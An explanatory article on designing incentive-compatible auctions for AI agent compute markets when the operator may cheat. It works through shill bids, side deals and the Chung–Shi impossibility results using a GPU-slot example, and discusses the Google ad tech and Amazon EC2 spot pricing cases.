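# Incentive-compatible markets for AI agent services when the market operator is strategic

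## What does it mean for a market operator to be strategic?

A market operator, such as an auction house or an online advertising exchange, collects bids, decides who gets served and handles payments. In mechanism design, the study of how to design market rules, economists usually ask how buyers and sellers will behave under a given set of rules and assume the operator will apply those rules as announced. A strategic operator departs from its announced rules whenever it benefits from doing so.

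AI agents, programs that act on behalf of a person or a firm, have begun to trade through operators of this kind. An updated version of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a group of sites from early 2026, including ClawGig, ClawTasks and WORQ, where agents list services, bid for jobs and pass work on to other agents, sometimes with payment held in escrow. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines a marketplace where agents can hire people through an API. An account there named "Cursor Agent" posted paid subtasks, although the researchers could not rule out that a person was running it. If the operator of such a market will break its own rules when that is profitable, what can anyone still guarantee to buyers, and what must be given up to guarantee it?

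Several parties can stand between a buyer and the machine that does the work. Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026) separate four roles in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (a polymatroid is a mathematical description of capacity that several services share). In their example, the buyer is a personal AI agent on a phone in a smart building. It needs planning and knowledge retrieval within a fraction of a second, and the phone is too weak to supply them. The resource owner, or seller, supplies computing power and bandwidth. An integrator bundles these into a single service and decides before the bidding how much of it to offer. The operator runs the auction.

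One firm can hold more than one of these roles. A large cloud company typically owns the hardware and does the bundling. Lovén and colleagues worry most about a firm that both bundles and operates, such as an edge provider (a company with servers close to the user) that hosts AI models and also runs the marketplace for them. That firm knows the true supply, picks the winners and holds the money.

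### Two GPU slots and four buyers

Suppose an operator is selling two identical slots, each for one hour on a graphics processor (GPU). Four agents want one slot each, and they value a slot at 10, 8, 5 and 2. These values are private, meaning that each agent knows only its own. An agent's utility is its value minus its payment if it gets a slot, and zero if it gets nothing and pays nothing. For example, the agent that values a slot at 8 gains 3 if it gets one for 5, and loses 1 if it gets one for 9.

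The operator announces a uniform-price version of the second-price auction. Every agent submits one sealed bid, the two highest bids win, and both winners pay the highest losing bid. If all four agents bid their values, the agents with values of 10 and 8 win, each pays 5, and the operator receives 10. The winners gain 5 and 3, which brings the total gain, including the operator's 10, to 18. No other allocation could produce more, because the slots go to the two agents that value them most.

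None of the four agents can do better by lying. The agent that values a slot at 8 faces bids of 10, 5 and 2. It wins with any bid above 5, and it pays 5 however much it bid. If it bid 4, it would lose the slot to the agent at 5 and forgo a gain of 3. The agent that values a slot at 5 faces bids of 10, 8 and 2. To win, it would have to bid more than 8, and it would then pay 8 for something worth 5 to it. In each case the other agents' bids set the price, and the agent's own bid determines only whether it wins at that price. An agent that bids its true value therefore wins exactly when the slot is worth more to it than the price.

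A dominant strategy is one that does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other players do. A mechanism is truthful for buyers if honest bidding is a dominant strategy for them. Much of the literature uses the term "dominant-strategy incentive compatible", or DSIC.

The argument goes back to William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), which made it for a single item. Vickrey also showed that when *m* identical items go to buyers who want one each, open bidding stops at the (*m*+1)st highest value, which is the 5 in the GPU example. He stressed the practical advantage that a bidder needs to work out only what the item is worth to itself. When winners pay their own bids, bidding the full value guarantees zero gain, so each bidder has to guess at its rivals. In Vickrey's simplest case, *N* bidders compete for one item, their values are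 spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in equilibrium each bids (*N*−1)/*N* of its value. With four bidders, each would bid a quarter less than its value, but to get this right they would need to know how many rivals they had and how the rivals' values were spread.

Real services share capacity in more complicated ways than two identical slots do. The standard generalisation is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other buyers. In the GPU example, the slots would have gone to the agents at 8 and 5 if the agent at 10 had been absent. Because the agent at 10 takes a slot that the agent at 5 would have won, it pays 5, as before.

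*Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) tested these payments by searching for profitable lies in simulated markets for AI services, with 8 to 90 agents and four levels of capacity. On two of the test instances, the largest gain it found was below 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error and matches the theory. The result for a rival market design is more informative. That design searched for prices in a fixed 15 steps and then rationed places by reported surplus, so agents could get priority by reporting a higher surplus. The incentive to report truthfully depends on executing the allocation rule exactly, and an approximation that takes less computation can remove it. The simulated operator always followed its instructions, so these tests did not cover a strategic operator.

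### Myerson's lemma

How much freedom does a designer have in setting prices if buyers are to bid honestly? Almost none, by a result of the economist Roger Myerson from 1981. Fix the bids of everyone else. Let *x*(*b*) be the chance that a bid of *b* wins and *p*(*b*) the payment it leads to on average. Suppose also that a bid of zero pays nothing. The mechanism is then truthful for buyers exactly when two conditions hold:

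- The chance of winning, *x*(*b*), never falls as the bid rises.
- The payment is *p*(*b*) = *b*·*x*(*b*) − ∫₀ᵇ *x*(*t*) d*t*.

When each bid either wins or loses with certainty, a winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won under the formula, and a loser pays nothing. For the agent bidding 8, *x* jumps from 0 to 1 at a bid of 5, so the integral from 0 to 8 is 3 and the payment is 8 − 3 = 5.

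The proof is short enough to follow, and Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) sets it out in full. Take two possible values for the same buyer, *v* and a smaller one *t*. A buyer at *v* must not prefer to pose as *t*, and a buyer at *t* must not prefer to pose as *v*. Writing out both requirements and collecting the payments in the middle gives

*t*·[*x*(*v*) − *x*(*t*)] ≤ *p*(*v*) − *p*(*t*) ≤ *v*·[*x*(*v*) − *x*(*t*)].

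Since *v* is larger than *t*, the left end can be at most the right end only if *x*(*v*) is at least *x*(*t*), which is the first condition. Letting *t* approach *v* then shows that a buyer must pay *z* per unit of any extra probability of winning gained at a bid of *z*. Adding up these payments from zero to the actual bid gives the payment formula.

The operator of the GPU market therefore has to charge 5 if it wants honest bids and wants the slots to go to the two agents that value them most. But 5 is a losing bid, which the winners never see in a sealed auction, so they have to trust the operator to report the price truthfully.

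Lovén and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee assumes the operator will collect every bid unaltered, compute the prescribed allocation, charge the prescribed payments, and keep bid information from buyers affiliated with it. Vickrey recognized part of this problem in 1961. He noted that a seller could insert a "shill", a fake bid just under the top one, and suggested that bidders send their bids to a trustworthy holder who would pass them all on at once. This protects bidders as long as the holder is trustworthy, so they still have to trust whoever handles their bids.

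### Blocks and their producers

For decades most auction theory did not pursue this question further, but blockchains made it hard to ignore. A blockchain is a shared ledger to which a network of computers adds transactions in batches called blocks, each with a maximum size. In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, Roughgarden (2021) put Bitcoin's capacity at roughly 5 transactions a second and Ethereum's at roughly 15, far below demand. Users therefore attach bids to their transactions. For each block, a single participant, the block producer (a "miner" in the papers of the time), chooses which waiting transactions to include.

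The block producer is in effect an auctioneer that nobody has reason to trust. It has complete control over what goes into its block, can add its own transactions at no cost that look like anyone else's, and can easily make private deals with users. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2025) recounts that a few researchers had treated the choice of transactions as a mechanism design problem by 2018 and 2019, and that a research programme developed after Roughgarden stated the properties a good mechanism should satisfy.

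His model of a transaction fee mechanism has three rules. The allocation rule picks the transactions for the block, the payment rule sets what each transaction pays the block's producer, and the burning rule sets how much each pays that the protocol destroys or sends elsewhere. The producer can disobey only the allocation rule, because the blockchain's own software computes payments and burns from the finished block. The producer can therefore move prices only by changing the block's contents.

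*Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung and Shi, 2021) splits the allocation into two steps. The producer chooses which bids to include in the block, and the software then chooses which of those to confirm. A bid can therefore be included only to set the price. With room for three bids, the GPU auction would include the bids of 10, 8 and 5, confirm the 10 and the 8, and charge each of those two bidders 5.

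On a blockchain, software that the block producer doesn't control computes the prices. This is the main difference to keep in mind when applying blockchain results to a market in GPU time. The operator of an ordinary marketplace computes the prices itself, from bids that only it sees, so it has more ways to cheat than a block producer has. Separate research on credible auctions covers whether such an operator can gain from deviations that look honest to each individual buyer.

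### Three demands on a fee mechanism

Roughgarden first set out three requirements in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020), a report on a proposed reform of Ethereum's fees. Chung and Shi kept the first two and made the third stricter.

A mechanism meets the familiar requirement of being truthful for buyers, or "user incentive compatible", if each buyer maximises their expected utility by bidding their true value, whatever the others bid, provided that the operator implements the rules honestly. The definition doesn't cover what a buyer should do once the operator cheats.

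A mechanism is incentive-compatible for the operator ("miner incentive compatible") if, whatever bids arrive, the operator maximises its expected revenue by adding no fake bids and serving exactly the buyers that the allocation rule picks. Roughgarden defines revenue as what real buyers pay the operator, minus any burn on the operator's own fake bids and a small cost of processing each transaction. Payments on fake bids don't count, since the operator pays them to itself. He also assumes the operator is myopic, meaning it cares only about the current block. A marketplace with a reputation to protect may have reasons to be honest that this definition leaves out.

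A strategic operator can also make side deals with buyers. Chung and Shi call a mechanism side-contract-proof for coalitions of size *c* if no group of the operator and between one and *c* buyers can raise its joint expected utility by deviating, whatever the remaining buyers bid. Joint utility is the right measure because the members can split the proceeds afterwards in a binding contract. The definition ignores deals among buyers alone. The rationale is that blockchain users come and go and have trouble finding one another, whereas the big block producers are well known. That reasoning looks weaker for AI agents. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* points out that agents can be replicated, and a single firm might place several of the bids in a market.

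Roughgarden's own version of the third demand, "OCA-proofness" (OCA stands for off-chain agreement), is weaker. It requires that there be some bidding strategy, not necessarily the truthful one, that never makes a buyer pay more than its value. When all buyers use that strategy and the operator follows the rules, there must be no private arrangement of bids, allocations and transfers that would leave the operator and every participating buyer strictly better off.

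The GPU auction shows how the two tests differ. Suppose the operator asks the agent at 5 to bid 7.90. The agents at 10 and 8 still win, but now pay 7.90 each. The operator takes in 15.80 instead of 10 and can share the extra 5.80 with its accomplice. The auction therefore fails Chung and Shi's test, side-contract-proofness, with a coalition of the operator and just one buyer. It passes Roughgarden's test, OCA-proofness, because the deal only moves money among the five parties, who together still end up with 18. *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024) describes OCA-proofness as a guard against the operator and users stealing from the protocol, for instance by settling privately to escape a burn. Side-contract-proofness is stricter because it also protects the buyers left out of the deal. Those buyers are the ones who need protection in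 a commercial marketplace, so the stricter test is more relevant there. However, Chung and Shi proved that it is incompatible with truthful bidding whenever capacity is limited, unless the mechanism never serves anyone.

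## How can an operator profit by breaking its own rules?

The operator of the GPU market can also raise the price on its own by entering a fake bid. It reads the four real bids and adds one at 7.90. The winners then pay 7.90 each instead of 5, as in the side deal with the agent at 5, and the operator collects 15.80 instead of 10. It keeps all the extra money because it has no accomplice to share it with.

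The winners' gains shrink from 5 and 3 to 2.10 and 0.10. A fake bid of 9 would be too high, because it would win a slot and leave the agent that bid 10 as the only paying customer. That agent would pay the highest losing bid, 8, so the operator would earn less than it does by being honest. The best fake bid is just below the second-highest real bid, and the operator can place it there because it sees the bids first.

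Neither winner can tell that the operator cheated. Each knows only its own bid, that it won and what it paid, and it would have paid the same 7.90 in an honest auction where some third agent had bid 7.90. If all four agents shared their bids, they could establish that none of them bid 7.90, but the operator could reply that there was a fifth bidder. Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2024), in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, give a one-item example in which an auctioneer facing bids of $10 and $5 poses as another buyer and bids $9. They point out that it is hard to audit online auctions or verify who is taking part.

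An agent that buys a slot every hour has reason to be suspicious if the price is repeatedly just under its own bid. The usual test of whether a buyer can detect cheating excludes this evidence, because it assumes the buyer accepts any outcome that some possible set of rival bids could explain, however unlikely. Lovén and colleagues defend the test for one-off buyers, who can reject an outcome only if it is impossible.

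### Four departures from the rules

Lovén and colleagues list four ways to cheat in a market for computing services and identify which assumption about honest operators each one breaks.

An operator can sometimes raise its revenue by pretending to have less capacity than it does. Suppose the third agent in the GPU market valued a slot at 3 instead of 5. Selling both slots would bring in 6, but hiding one would bring in 8, because the agent who values a slot at 10 would win the other and pay 8. The agent who values a slot at 8 would get nothing while a slot stood idle. With the third agent's original value of 5, hiding a slot would lower revenue from 10 to 8. Hiding capacity breaks the assumption that the operator finds the best allocation of its actual capacity, even if the auction software runs perfectly on the false figure. The integrator that bundles the capacity may also misreport it.

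Favouring an affiliated buyer breaks the same assumption about the allocation. Suppose the operator's parent company owns the agent at 5, and the operator treats that agent's bid as if it were 9. The agent at 8 loses, and its bid sets the price, so the agent at 10 pays 8. The parent company gets 8 in cash and a slot worth 5, for a total of 13, compared with 10 from an honest auction. The total gain drops from 18 to 15 because one slot goes to an agent that values it at 5 instead of one that values it at 8.

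Price manipulation breaks the assumption that the operator charges the prescribed payments. The standard method is to submit fake bids, but Lovén and colleagues show that the operator can also alter a real one. In their example, two agents share a server that can supply up to 2 units to each agent and 3 units in total. One agent bids 10 per unit and gets 2 units, and the other bids 5 per unit and gets the remaining unit. Under the VCG rule, the high bidder pays a total of 5 for the one unit it takes from the other agent. If the operator changes the low bid to 6, the high bidder still gets 2 units but pays 6.

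Anyone policing such a market could catch an invented buyer by checking every bidder's identity, but that check wouldn't detect a rewritten bid. Rewriting a bid also breaks the assumption that the operator collects every bid unaltered, and Lovén and colleagues don't pair that assumption with a departure of its own.

An operator that leaks bids to affiliates breaks the assumption that it keeps bid information to itself. In the GPU auction, a leak doesn't help an agent that only wants a slot at a good price, since bidding its true value is already its best choice whatever its rivals bid. It does help an affiliated agent that is willing to lose. Once the agent that values a slot at 5 knows that the second-highest bid is 8, it can bid 7.90 without winning and raise its parent company's revenue. When winners pay their own bids, a leak helps the buyer directly. If the other three agents have bid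 6, 4 and 1.50, an agent that values a slot at 10 and sees those bids can win with 4.01.

### Auctions that make fake bids unprofitable

*Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) studies whether the format of a single-item auction can remove the incentive to enter fake bids. In the paper's model, the real bidders' values are independent draws from a known distribution. Fake bidders care only about what the real bidders pay, and they see every earlier move before making their own.

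An auction is weakly shill-proof if it has an equilibrium in which the fake bidders never enter a serious bid. In that equilibrium, fake bidding doesn't increase the operator's profit on average, given what the operator learns as the auction proceeds. An auction is strongly shill-proof if fake bidding doesn't increase the operator's profit even when the operator knows every real bidder's value.

The English auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, meets the weak standard but not the strong one. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. If the operator made a take-it-or-leave-it offer to one bidder, its best price would be 5, which sells half the time and earns 2.50 on average. The operator openly sets this price, called the monopoly price, as the reserve, the lowest price at which it will sell. Bidding starts at 5, and the second-last bidder drops out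 at 6.

The operator can now sell for 6 or use a fake bid to push the price to 7. The remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 10, so the bidder would accept 7 three times out of four. That gives the operator average revenue of 5.25, which is less than the 6 it can get by selling now. But if the operator knew that the bidder's value was 10, it would push the price to 9.90. Its honesty depends on not knowing the bidder's value and on the distribution of values being "regular", a technical condition that the even spread satisfies.

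A fake bid can earn the operator more than a reserve price fixed in advance, because the operator chooses it after seeing the real bids. In the GPU market, a reserve of 7.90 would have had the same effect as the fake bid of 7.90. But the operator would have had to guess where the bids would fall, and a reserve of 8.50 would have left one slot unsold.

In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. A fake bid ends the auction and leaves the operator with an unsold item, so the operator can't profit from one even if it knows the bidders' values. Komo and colleagues prove that, among revenue-maximising auctions where everyone can see every move, only the Dutch auction with a suitable reserve is strongly shill-proof. Part of the reason is that winners must pay their own bids. If the price depended on other bids, an operator facing a single real bidder would enter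 whichever fake bids made that bidder pay most.

But bidders who pay what they bid have no reason to bid truthfully. Komo and colleagues show that no revenue-maximising auction can meet even the weak standard if it is truthful for buyers and lets each bidder move only once. They prove this for a single item and note that the results also limit what auctions of several units can achieve.

A reserve price can leave capacity idle, and an unsold GPU-hour is worthless afterwards. If the item must always go to the bidder that values it most, and every move is public, then the auction must sell by lowering the price, as a Dutch auction does, whenever all the values are below the monopoly price. Otherwise, for some regular distribution of values, the operator can profit from fake bids. Komo and colleagues point to fish auctions in Honolulu and Sydney, which also sell perishable goods. They start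 at an intermediate price, which rises if someone bids and falls if nobody does.

Fake bids are common enough in ordinary auctions to be a practical concern. Komo and colleagues quote conditions of sale that let a Christie's auctioneer "move the bidding backwards or forwards" at will. eBay forbids fake bids, yet a 2020 study they cite found that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors were shills. On eBay, however, it is the sellers who have the motive to place fake bids, and the platform claims to look for shills.

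### Google's advertising auctions

The best-documented case of an operator favouring itself is Google's display advertising business on the open web. When someone opens a web page, software auctions the advertising space on it. The website's publisher sells the space through a program called an ad server, advertisers bid through buying tools, and an exchange matches the two. Google owned a leading product at each stage: the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX and the buying tool Google Ads (also known as AdWords). It therefore ran auctions while working for both the buyers and the sellers.

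The US government sued Google in January 2023. The Department of Justice (2025) says its complaint alleged acquisitions and "anticompetitive auction manipulation" over more than 15 years. In a passage that Chitra and colleagues quote, the government alleged that Google could manipulate "auction dynamics" in ways that let it overcharge advertisers.

What the court found is narrower. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema held that Google had unlawfully acquired and maintained monopolies in publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied DFP to AdX. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) notes that a further claim, about advertiser ad networks, failed for lack of evidence. Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025), a law firm's account of the decision, picks out three policies that helped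 the two products become and stay dominant:

- "First Look" gave bids on AdX a chance to win before anyone considered bids from other exchanges, some of which were higher.
- "Last Look" let AdX adjust its bids after seeing the highest bid from a rival exchange, in what was otherwise a sealed auction.
- "Unified Pricing" rules stopped publishers that used DFP from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

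The European Commission reached similar conclusions in September 2025, finding that Google had favoured its own services at the expense of rivals, advertisers and publishers (*Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, 2025). According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, the Commission found that DFP gave AdX advance notice of the best bid from competing exchanges, and that Google Ads placed its bids mainly on AdX.

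Google disputes much of this. In *Our remedies proposal in the DOJ ad tech case*, Google calls the US ruling narrow and says it phased out First Look and Last Look years ago. It called the European fine "unjustified" (Tamsut, 2025, *European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case*), and in January 2026 it asked for the decision to be annulled.

Rival firms have made further accusations that no US court has yet ruled on. According to PPC Land, the exchange operator Index Exchange has sued over Project Poirot, a Google programme from 2017. Index Exchange alleges that one of Google's buying tools cut its bids on rival exchanges by as much as 90% while submitting full-price bids through AdX.

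First Look resembles the departure in which an operator favours affiliated buyers, and Last Look is a leak to an affiliate. Two authorities have now found that Google, a very large operator, did such things, so these departures happen in practice. But neither policy involves a fake bid, and Google publicly announced the Unified Pricing rules in 2019 and then applied them, so those weren't a departure from its rules. The test in competition law is whether a dominant firm harmed competition, and a firm can do that while following its own rules. A guarantee that an operator will follow its announced rules therefore doesn't protect against rules written in its favour.

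The case is also weak evidence about how often smaller operators cheat. PPC Land reports that Google held 91% of the publisher ad server market, so publishers had few alternatives. Buyers might leave a new marketplace for agent services far more easily if they caught it leaking bids. But such abuse is hard to catch. The abuse that the Commission identified began in 2014, and its decision came eleven years later.

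Remedies so far have restricted Google's conduct without breaking up its business. On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema declined to order a sale of AdX or DFP. She instead banned First Look and Last Look for open-web display ads, ended Unified Pricing and required Google to make real-time AdX bids available to rival ad servers. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google also agreed to disclose how its "black-box advertising auctions work" and to stop discriminatory bidding by AdWords. A court-appointed monitor will oversee compliance for six years.

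*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the judge gave too little weight to evidence that Google found a new way to favour itself each time it dropped an old one. If that is right, an operator will always find ways to break its rules that a list of banned practices doesn't yet cover. The European Commission has said that a breakup could be necessary, and *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that the question was still open in mid-September 2026.

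### Amazon's spot prices

An older case is Amazon's sale of spare capacity in its cloud service, EC2, which began in late 2009 and looked like an auction. Customers bid for virtual machines called spot instances, paid a changing "spot price", and kept the machines for as long as their bids stayed above that price. Amazon published the price and said that it changed with supply and demand, but did not disclose the exact method for setting it. Many users and researchers believed Amazon's description.

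Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues tested that belief in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (2011), using Amazon's published price histories for different types of machine in several regions. For each history, they calculated the fraction of time the spot price was at or below each level. When they expressed the prices as a fraction of Amazon's ordinary price for the same machine, many of the patterns looked alike, and most of the movement was within a narrow band. Separate markets, each with its own supply and demand, should have produced different patterns.

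They then built a model in which a hidden reserve price moved at random within that band, and it generated price histories consistent with the real ones. They concluded that customers were usually paying a hidden minimum generated by Amazon's software, rather than a price set by bids.

The study infers this from price patterns, and it doesn't prove that Amazon broke a promise. A hidden minimum that moved at random is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that the price changed with supply and demand, but the company had never disclosed its exact method. Random movement within a fixed band also looks different from the fake bid of 7.90, which the operator bases on the bids it has just read. The study does show that buyers can easily mistake a price set by the operator for one set by competition.

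Amazon changed its spot pricing in late 2017. Prices now move gradually with longer-term supply and demand, and customers pay the current price without having to bid, although they can still set a maximum. The findings therefore describe the earlier system.

The method is still useful, because an AI agent that buys computing time every hour could run similar tests continuously if it had the data. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues could do their work only because Amazon published its past prices. If an operator shows each buyer only its own bill, outsiders have far less to analyse.

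## Can one fee rule resist buyers, the operator and side deals at once?

When capacity is limited, no nontrivial fee rule can resist buyers, the operator and side deals at once, even if the operator never enters a fake bid. Chung and Shi proved that, with finite capacity, the only fee mechanism that is both truthful for buyers and proof against a side contract between the operator and a single buyer is the trivial one, which never serves anyone and never pays the operator.

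The theorem holds even if the mechanism randomizes, burns any share of the payments or uses losing bids to set the price, and even if the services on sale differ in size. A side contract with one buyer is the smallest form of collusion the definition covers, so any mechanism that resists deals with larger groups must also resist this one.

The proof first shows that the operator's revenue must be zero, however much capacity there is. It then shows that if capacity is limited, no one can be served.

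### Why the operator can earn nothing

In the GPU auction, the operator pays the agent that would otherwise bid 5 to bid 7.90. This side deal works because the operator's revenue depends on a bid that the agent can change without losing money. Chung and Shi show that, to prevent such deals, a mechanism has to remove this dependence for every bid, and that doing so leaves the operator no revenue.

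Take a mechanism without random draws that is truthful and side-contract-proof, and fix every bid except one buyer's. By Myerson's lemma, that buyer faces a threshold price *p*. If it bids *p* or more, it wins and pays *p*. If it bids less, it loses and pays nothing. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Revenue stays the same as long as the buyer's bid stays on one side of *p*. Moving the bid around on that side changes neither what the buyer gets nor what it pays. If one such bid earned the operator more than another, a buyer whose true value was the less lucrative bid could submit the more lucrative one at no cost, and the two could share the extra revenue.
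2. Revenue doesn't jump at *p* either. Suppose it were higher by Δ when the buyer wins. A buyer with a value of *p* − ε, where ε is smaller than Δ, gains nothing by bidding honestly. If it bids *p* instead, it loses ε and the operator gains Δ, so together they are ahead by Δ − ε. If revenue were higher by Δ when the buyer loses, a buyer with a value of *p* + ε could lose on purpose, giving up ε so that the operator gains Δ.
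3. Revenue therefore doesn't depend on this buyer's bid, and the same reasoning applies to every other buyer. Now lower all the bids to zero, one at a time. Revenue never changes along the way. At the end it is zero, because nobody pays more than they bid, so it was zero at the start.

The GPU auction fails this test. Lowering the bid of 2 to zero leaves the price at 5 and the revenue at 10. But if the bid of 5 also drops to zero, the highest losing bid is zero and the operator loses all its revenue, even though the agent that bid 5 never gets a slot.

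Chung and Shi credit an anonymous reviewer with a shorter argument for the case where gains and revenue change smoothly with the bid. Let *u*(*b*) be the gain of a buyer with value *v* when it bids *b*, and *R*(*b*) the operator's revenue. Truthfulness means *u* is highest at *b* = *v*, so *u*′(*v*) = 0. Side-contract-proofness means *u* + *R* is also highest there, so *u*′(*v*) + *R*′(*v*) = 0. Subtracting gives *R*′(*v*) = 0 for every *v*, so the revenue doesn't depend on the buyer's bid.

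Random draws need a different proof because a bid may win only some of the time. Chung and Shi treat the operator and the buyer as a single bidder whose net payment is π(*b*) = *p*(*b*) − *R*(*b*), where *p*(*b*) is now the buyer's average payment. If this pair can't gain by misreporting the buyer's value, π must satisfy the same inequality that the proof of Myerson's lemma uses for *p*. Therefore, *p* and π must both rise by the amount Myerson's formula gives as the bid rises from zero to *b*. Their difference is the operator's revenue, which therefore can't change with the bid. Lowering the bids to zero one by one then completes the proof as before.

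This part of the proof holds even without scarcity. Suppose the operator had slots for everyone, sold them at a fixed price of 4 and kept the revenue. The agents who value a slot at 10, 8 and 5 would buy, and the agent who values it at 2 would not. The operator could then sell that agent a slot at the official price of 4 and secretly refund 3. The agent would gain 1 and the operator would net 1.

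The operator can also make a side deal while running the auction honestly, because it only needs a buyer that will take money to misreport its value. An auditor could miss the deal even after confirming that the marketplace's software applied the announced rules to every bid it received.

"Zero revenue" here means zero revenue from bids. Block producers also receive a fixed reward for each block, which Chung and Shi leave out of the model because it doesn't affect anyone's incentives. The operator of a compute market could similarly charge a flat subscription, but not a percentage commission, because that would vary with the bids.

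### Why limited capacity rules out the rest

A fixed price can resist all three when there is enough capacity to serve every buyer willing to pay it, provided the whole payment is burned so that the operator keeps none of it. All of those buyers are served, and no side deal can improve on that outcome. This stops working when demand exceeds capacity.

Suppose the market sells two GPU slots at a fixed price of 4 each and burns all the revenue. The agents that value a slot at 10, 8 and 5 all want one. The rules can't favour the highest bids, because the agent at 5 would then have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose they allocate the slots by lottery instead, and the agent at 5 loses. It would gain 1 from a slot at this price, so it can offer the operator up to 1 to replace one of the winners. The operator earns nothing by honouring the draw, so it would gain from accepting any offer.

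If the draw had left out the agent at 10, that agent could have offered up to 6. If all three agents can make offers, the agents at 10 and 8 will each pay a little over 1 to keep the agent at 5 out. Including the official price of 4, each then pays about 5, the same as in the original second-price auction, so the side payments bring back price competition outside the rules.

Chung and Shi's general argument has the same form. It starts with any mechanism that pays the operator nothing but sometimes serves a buyer, and a set of bids at which a bid of *b* wins. Suppose more newcomers than there are slots then arrive, each with a value of *b* + ε, so at least one gets no slot. The operator asks this newcomer to bid *b* and treats that bid as the original winning one, while ignoring the other newcomers. The newcomer now gets a slot for at most *b*, so it gains at least ε, and the operator loses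 nothing. The deal is profitable, so the mechanism is not side-contract-proof.

If the mechanism chooses winners at random, the crowd has to be larger. Suppose the market has *B* slots and the bid of *b* wins with probability *x*. Among *n* newcomers who each value a slot at *b* + ε, at least one wins with probability *B*/*n* or less, so its expected gain from honest bidding is at most (*b* + ε)·*B*/*n*. The deal is worth at least ε·*x* to that newcomer, which is more than it can expect from honest bidding once *n* exceeds *B*·(*b* + ε)/(ε·*x*). With two slots, a bid of 4 that wins half the time and newcomers that value a slot at 5, a crowd of 21 is enough. The newcomer least likely to win can then expect at most 0.48 from honest bidding and at least 0.50 from the deal.

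Unlike the argument about revenue, this one requires the operator to ignore real bids, so it might not apply to a market that removed this power. Chung and colleagues cite earlier work in which several parties run the auction jointly using cryptography. That design can be truthful, incentive-compatible for the operator and proof against deals with one buyer, but not against deals with two buyers.

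A fee rule fails the theorem's standard if it breaks down in a single crowded hour. Crowding can be rare, though. Chung and colleagues found that 5,840 of the 256,595 blocks Ethereum produced between 1 January and 5 February 2024 were full, or about 2.3%. A fixed price that is burned would have met every requirement in the other blocks. But a place is worth most when others are competing for it, so the full blocks may matter out of proportion to their number.

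### A weaker requirement that also fails

Roughgarden's weaker requirement, off-chain-agreement proofness, concerns only the joint gain of the operator and all the buyers, which is the value of the slots to the buyers that get them minus whatever the rules burn. There must be a way of bidding, with each bid based only on that buyer's own value, that always maximizes this gain when the operator follows the rules.

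The GPU auction passes this test, but the burned price of 4 fails. If the draw picks the agents at 8 and 5, the group gains 13 minus the 8 burned, or 5. Serving the agents at 10 and 8 would have produced a gain of 10. No buyer can tell from its own value alone whether it should refrain from bidding, so independent bidding can't always ensure that the draw picks the two highest-value agents.

Roughgarden left open whether any mechanism could meet all three conditions when demand exceeds capacity. Chung and colleagues showed that if capacity is finite and the mechanism is truthful, meaning buyers are supposed to bid their true values, it cannot be incentive-compatible for both buyers and the operator and also off-chain-agreement-proof, unless it never serves anyone. This holds even for randomised mechanisms.

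They start with a simpler property, global side-contract-proofness, which requires the group's joint gain to be highest when everyone plays honestly. Without random draws, the proof is short:

- The winners must be the highest bidders. Otherwise a high-value loser could swap bids with a lower-value winner and raise the group's total.
- The amount burned can depend only on how many slots are sold. If two sets of bids sold the same number but burned different amounts, the group could always imitate the cheaper set.
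- When enough buyers have high values, the mechanism must sell as many slots as it ever does. Otherwise the group could gain by arranging for it to sell more.
- With one more high-value buyer than that number of slots, truthfulness requires each winner to pay the highest losing bid. The operator can then add a fake bid just below the lowest winning one. The price rises, the burn stays the same, and the operator keeps the difference.

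Suppose the GPU auction has a minimum price of 2 per slot and burns that 2 on every sale. The agents that bid 10 and 8 still pay 5 each, so the auction burns 4 and the operator keeps 6. If the operator adds a fake bid of 7.90, the winners pay 15.80 in total, the burn is still 4, and the operator keeps 11.80.

The proof for mechanisms with random draws relies on the operator being able to add or drop, for free, a bid that has no chance of winning. Such a bid can't affect the operator's revenue or the group's total gain, so it can't affect the buyers' combined gain either. Suppose two agents bid 10 for the two slots and a third bids 9.99. The third agent has no chance, and either of the others would lose if it bid below 9.99, so truthful pricing leaves each of them a gain of at most 0.01. As the third bid approaches 10, their possible gain shrinks towards zero. But the third bid can't affect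 their combined gain, so that gain must be zero even when the third agent bids far less.

Repeating this argument with fewer bids tied at the top shows that an agent bidding alone, with slots to spare, also gains nothing, however highly it values a slot. But such an agent could gain by bidding less than its value, since it would keep some chance of winning and pay no more than the lower bid, so the mechanism isn't truthful. Chung and colleagues extend the proof from global side-contract-proofness to the weaker off-chain-agreement proofness, again for mechanisms that ask buyers to bid their true values.

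The two impossibility results differ in what they assume:

| | Chung and Shi | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make a deal | The operator and one buyer | The operator and all the buyers |
| Where the profit can come from | Other buyers or the protocol | The protocol only |
| What else the mechanism must satisfy | Truthful for buyers | Truthful for buyers and incentive-compatible for the operator |
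| Mechanisms that don't ask for true values | Also impossible | A contrived exception exists |

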